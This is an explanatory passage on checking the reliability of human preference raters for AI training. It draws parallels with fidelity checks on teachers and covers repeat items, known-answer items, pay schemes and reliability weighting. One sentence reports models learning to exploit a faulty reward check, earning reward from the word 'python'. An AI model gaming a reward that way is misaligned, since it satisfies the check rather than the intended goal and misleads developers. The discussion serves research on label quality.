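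A booster session for raters would repeat the calibration items after a few weeks. It could correct a rater who has forgotten a rule, but it could also undo a justified change of mind, such as when a rater has learned from experience that confident answers are often wrong. Retraining also leaves the raters' earlier labels in the data. Developers would have to find and replace the labels from the bad period, which is possible only if they stored the date and the rater's identity with each label.

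### What an average score hides

Suppose each teaching trial has five steps. A teacher carries out four of them perfectly but gives the wrong consequence half the time, after right and wrong answers alike. The overall fidelity score is

(4 × 100% + 50%) / 5 = 90%

A supervisor would probably be pleased with that, but the contingency is zero and the child is learning nothing from the rewards.

*The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* (Diffley, Kubina and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Cook and colleagues (2015) and others suggesting that a trainer's overall score can rise without every step improving, and that performance on individual steps varies widely. Scoring each step separately reveals this. A stricter rule, which counts a step as correct only if the trainer never got it wrong, hides fewer errors than averages or rating scales do, but it gives a step the same score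 whether the trainer got it wrong once or twenty times.

Diffley and colleagues interviewed nine experts in precision teaching, a system in which teachers chart how quickly and accurately pupils respond. The experts thought that the system tolerates some errors but that teachers should not leave out any component. Checking only a teacher's average score across components can't enforce this rule, because perfect scores on the others can make up for a missing one.

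By the same arithmetic, a rater who always picks the longer answer is 90% accurate if the longer answer is worse in only 10% of pairs. Developers could detect this by scoring raters separately on pairs where the longer answer is worse, pairs that contain a factual error, and pairs where one answer flatters the user. They would need reference answers and a guess about which features matter. Xu and colleagues' flip-rate estimates show that a good guess helps, since they worked well when based on the right feature.

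### Checkers miss errors too

Aguilar, Cooper and St. Peter (2023), in *Frequency of Implementation Errors Negatively Affects Accuracy of Fidelity Data*, showed novice observers scripted videos of a treatment that rewards the absence of problem behavior. The people in the videos followed the procedure 40%, 80% or 100% of the time. The observers' records were less accurate when the videos contained more errors.

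So a check can be least reliable when trainers make the most errors. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors when fidelity is 80%, but only two thirds when it is 40%. The records will show fidelity of 82% and 60%, so a 40-point difference will look like 22 points. Aguilar and colleagues conclude that checkers may need extra support when fidelity is low. Letting them review a recording they can pause seems an obvious way to provide it.

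The people or AI models that audit preference labels could have the same weakness. Developers can measure it by planting known errors, as Aguilar and colleagues did. If an auditor finds 70 of 100 deliberately flipped labels and also flags 140 others, the data probably contain about 140 / 0.7 = 200 real errors. This assumes that the auditor raises no false alarms and finds real errors as easily as planted ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because a random flip often lands on an easy pair, where it stands out, while raters probably make most of their own mistakes on close pairs. The true number would then be higher than 200.

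### Three ways to check a rater

Developers can check a rater by comparing the rater's labels with an expert's, including items with known answers, or repeating some items without warning. Liu and colleagues compared the expert check with the repeated items, using their model of a rater who judges a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest.

If an expert and a careful rater both follow the general pattern of preferences, the chance that their labels match is

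(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the comparisons are. For a single pair, c is 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p and pₑ are the chances that a careful rater and the expert prefer the first answer. When the rater sees the same item twice, the chance of a match is

(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ allows for a careful rater who changes the answer anyway. The second formula doesn't depend on how close the comparison is, because nobody else's taste comes into it.

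Suppose that for every pair, 70% of careful people, including experts, would choose the same answer, which makes c equal to 0.16. Let δ be 0.1. The table compares a fully careful rater with one who tosses a coin on a fifth of the items. The last column shows how many checks it takes to tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Careful rater matches | Partly careless rater matches | Checks needed |
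|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label | 58% | 56.4% | About 10,000 |
| Rater's own earlier label | 95% | 86% | About 110 |

Experts could do better by giving more weight to clear-cut pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated the best that any such test could do on four real datasets. On three of them, the test would still need 100 to 500 inspected items per rater to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. It needed far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. A few hundred inspections are hardly practical for someone who labels 1,000 items a week, and a company that could afford them might as well have the experts do the labeling.

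Repeated items are cheaper, but they can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes both times. Items with known answers can catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, if they include pairs where the longer answer is plainly worse. A short test of such items is good at finding raters who don't try at all, but not those who guess only some of the time. Someone who guesses at random on every item has only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the items, and so gets a tenth of them wrong, passes the same test 96% of the time. The test items also have to be clear-cut, or nobody could know the answers. Wu's experiments suggest that errors on close pairs do more damage to a reward model, so even a perfect score on the easy items may be a poor guide to a rater's accuracy on the labels that matter most.

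### How many repeats a drift check needs

For the less consistent reader in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, whose labels matched on 76% of about 80 repeats, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 80) = 0.094

or about 9 points either way. In a later set, one reader saw ten repeats and gave all ten the same label. That looks impressive, but it is compatible with a true self-agreement of only about 70%.

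A change over time is harder to detect, because both periods contribute sampling error. Let p be self-agreement in the first period and q in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual 5% significance test, the number of repeats needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Fall in self-agreement | Repeats needed in each period |
|---|---|
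| 85% to 80% | 900 |
| 85% to 75% | 250 |
| 85% to 70% | 120 |
| 85% to 65% | 70 |

For a rater who labels 1,000 items per period, 250 repeats add a quarter to the work. Developers could instead split the repeats among ten raters, 25 each. This would reveal a decline in the group's average, but not which raters caused it.

Falling self-agreement shows that a rater has become more erratic, but it may not reveal a steady change of standard, because someone who grows more lenient month by month may still agree with last week's labels. Developers can check for this drift by having the rater label the first month's items again in the sixth month and seeing which way the labels changed. Suppose 50 of 250 labels differ. If the rater is merely inconsistent, about 25 should have changed toward the longer answer and 25 toward the shorter one. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur by chance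 only about one time in 20, so it would be reasonable evidence of drift.

The mix of items should stay the same in both periods, because a change in the items can otherwise be mistaken for a change in how the rater judges them. Raters apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is, so Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some sentences from 2019 papers in their second batch.

### Paying for consistency

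Checks could also determine how much raters earn. Liu and colleagues analyzed this mathematically as a contract between a company that can't see how careful a rater is and a rater for whom care takes effort. They compared a fixed bonus for matching on enough repeated items with pay that rises with each match.

Success is measured by how far the company's result falls short of what it would get if it could observe the rater's care directly. With n repeats, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the steady scheme and 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 100 repeats to 400 cuts the shortfall to 25% of its former size under the steady scheme and to about 44% under the bonus.

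A single bonus motivates only raters near the threshold, because those who are almost sure to pass or fail gain very little from being slightly more careful. Pay that rises with every match rewards extra care at any level. But the formulas leave out constant factors, so they show which scheme improves faster with more checking, not which is better at 100 repeats.

The analysis assumes that careless raters answer at random. But raters who learned that their pay depended on consistency could collect the full bonus by always choosing the longer answer, without reading either. Developers can catch raters who always choose the answer on the left by switching the sides when they repeat an item, but this doesn't catch those who choose by length. Paying for consistency could therefore replace random errors with systematic ones, which more labels can't correct. A safer scheme would combine repeats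 with known-answer items that raters would get wrong if they used the obvious shortcuts.

### Weighting raters by reliability

When several people judge each item, developers can estimate which raters are reliable after collecting the labels. Huang and colleagues do this with a method that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). For each rater, the program keeps a table of how often the rater answers "first", "second" or "tie" for each possible true preference. Since nobody knows the true preferences, the program estimates them from its current tables, uses those estimates to update the tables, and repeats until neither changes much.

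In a simplified case without ties, suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose answer A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses answer B. If A is better, the chance of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If B is better, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. B is therefore four times as likely as A to be the better answer, even though most of the raters chose A.

The program then gives each pair a weight in training. It calculates how evenly the reliability-weighted votes are split, as an entropy H between 0 (unanimous) and 1 (evenly split), and sets the weight to

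½ [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

With λ at 1 and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 split has a weight of 0.51. Contested pairs still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones, so this step reduces their influence only moderately.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary vote counting in 12 setups, combining two language models, two datasets and three ways of training on preferences. The method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12, by a median of 2.4 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the win rate rose in 10 and fell slightly in 2. The largest gain came on a dataset where ordinary training had cut a Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. Weighting raised it only to 26.1%, so the model would have scored higher without the training.

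Most of the benefit came from re-estimating the labels. The table shows results for the Llama model trained with direct preference optimization on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote counting | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Pair weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Re-estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
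| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Vote counting without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |

The re-estimated labels also contained more ties (29% instead of 12%), which the program removed before training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping doubtful pairs. For comparison, dropping the pairs that raters felt least sure about (last row) achieved about half of the gain on Arena-Hard, but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2.

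The reliability estimates need enough labels per person. Most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had labeled very few items, so their scores mostly reflected a lack of data. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, lacks rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead. The method still helped there, but nobody can use those scores to find raters who need retraining. A single score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a rater makes. Someone who is right two thirds of the time in every category gets the same 0.67 as someone who never chooses the second answer but is otherwise always right.

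This method needs several people to judge the same items, whereas noise-corrected losses work with one label per item. The extra judgments cost more, and they help only if the raters' errors differ, because the program treats a bias that most raters share as correct.

### Better rewards and automatic delivery

A better reward for the wanted behavior can make up for some of a teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher wrongly withholds and wrongly gives rewards at the same rate e, and a raised hand earns m minutes of attention while a shout earns one. Raising a hand pays better if

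m > e / (1 − e)

Even at an error rate of 60%, where the contingency is negative, raising a hand is the better choice if it earns more than a minute and a half. This works only if mistaken rewards stay small, because a teacher who mistakenly gives shouts the longer reward too gains nothing. The clinical support is thin. Heaney's three learners did better with high-quality rewards that came late, but their teacher gave none for the wrong behavior.

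Making every reward larger doesn't help in GRPO, which rescales rewards, so doubling them all has no effect on the result. Raters can instead show how strongly they prefer an answer by marking it as much better or only slightly better than another. This adds information that larger rewards don't, but it depends on raters using the scale in the same way.

Automating reward delivery prevents human lapses, but only in the steps that are automated. A timer reliably tracks when five quiet minutes have passed, and the programs in the computer tasks produced rewards and errors at the rates the experimenters had set. In the robot-assisted lessons, however, educators still had to give rewards themselves, and omitted rewards were among the most common failures. Automation also requires a machine that can recognize the behavior, which is easier for a button press than for a polite request. Where that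 isn't possible, a teacher can at least mark the answer immediately by saying "Look!" and give the reward later.

For AI models, the counterpart is replacing the rater with a program or an AI judge, which researchers have tested extensively. It works well when the program checks the right thing. A program that checks the wrong thing makes the same mistake every time, unlike a tired rater, whose errors are irregular. A model can learn to exploit that mistake, as Egashira and colleagues' models did when the word "python" earned a reward. In the comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, the less accurate AI judges left a model worse than it was before training.

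### When agreement is the wrong goal

Several of these remedies make raters agree more, but more agreement doesn't necessarily mean better ratings. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a calibration round can teach everyone to choose the short one. Agreement between two raters then rises from 52% to 100%. The gap between the reward model's scores for short and long answers, which should be 0.41, grows for as long as training continues, and the developers no longer have any record that 40% of raters preferred long answers.

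Reliability weighting can do this without any meeting. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary and don't insist that only one answer is correct. If the same minority disagrees with the majority on every item, the program estimates that these people nearly always choose the "wrong" answer. In the extreme case, it counts their votes for the long answer as evidence for the short one.

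Requiring raters to agree can discard much of their feedback. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, which had two readers, counting only shared complaints would have thrown out 86% of the sentences that annoyed at least one reader, although each reader's complaints were fairly consistent.

Developers can tell whether a calibration round has removed mistakes or differences in taste by measuring how often raters agree with themselves as well as with each other. For example, before the round, raters might agree with themselves 84% of the time and with each other 74%. If the figures afterwards are 94% and 84%, the raters have become more careful but still differ in taste. If both figures are 84%, they are as careless as before but have adopted a common standard. This suggests limiting calibration to matters of fact and the meaning of the instructions, such as whether "helpful" includes comforting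 someone, and leaving raters free to disagree about the rest.

A mistake that everyone shares won't show up in either figure. If the instructions tell raters to prefer thorough answers, and the raters take this to mean long ones, training will make their labels more consistent but no better. Known-answer items won't reveal the problem if the person who wrote the instructions also chose the answers.

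Some errors that raters share come from the format of the task, so training raters can't fix them. Zamaraeva and colleagues found the phrase "rather than" seven times as often in 2026 language-technology papers as in 2019 ones, and about half of the 2026 papers contained a use that annoyed a given reader. Raters in public preference datasets favored answers that used it. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that each use looks reasonable in a single answer, and that a rater who compares two answers never sees the repetition. They also found that an open model used the phrase no more after preference training than before, which counts against their conjecture. If they are right, the remedy is to show raters longer texts or several answers by the same model, because even careful raters comparing single answers would make the same choice every time.

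The table grades each remedy by the evidence for it in each setting. "By analogy" means that the case for using a remedy with raters rests on results with trainers.

| Remedy | Evidence with trainers | Evidence with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Regular feedback based on data | Strong: large effects in several meta-analyses | By analogy; may teach raters to copy one another |
| Behavioral skills training, or calibration rounds | Strong: most consistent method in 118 studies | Weak: a definition and practice items left coders far apart |
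| Scoring each step or kind of item | Moderate: overall scores can hide faulty steps | Follows from arithmetic; needs a good guess about which features matter |
| Booster sessions | Limited: a few small experiments | By analogy |
| Checking the checkers | Limited: one experiment shows the problem, not the cure | Limited: AI judges can disagree about which labels are wrong |
| Better rewards | Limited: three learners, with late rewards only | No effect expected where training rescales rewards |
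| Automatic delivery | Indirect: reliable in computer tasks | Mixed: good with accurate checkers, harmful with poor ones |
| Reliability weighting | No close counterpart | Moderate: small gains in most tests; can silence a minority |
| Hidden repeats | No close counterpart | Moderate: efficient at finding random carelessness, blind to consistent errors |
| Known-answer items | Scripted videos serve the same purpose for observers | Limited: catch raters who guess throughout, miss partial carelessness |
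| Pay tied to checks | No close counterpart | Theoretical: a mathematical model that assumes careless raters answer at random |
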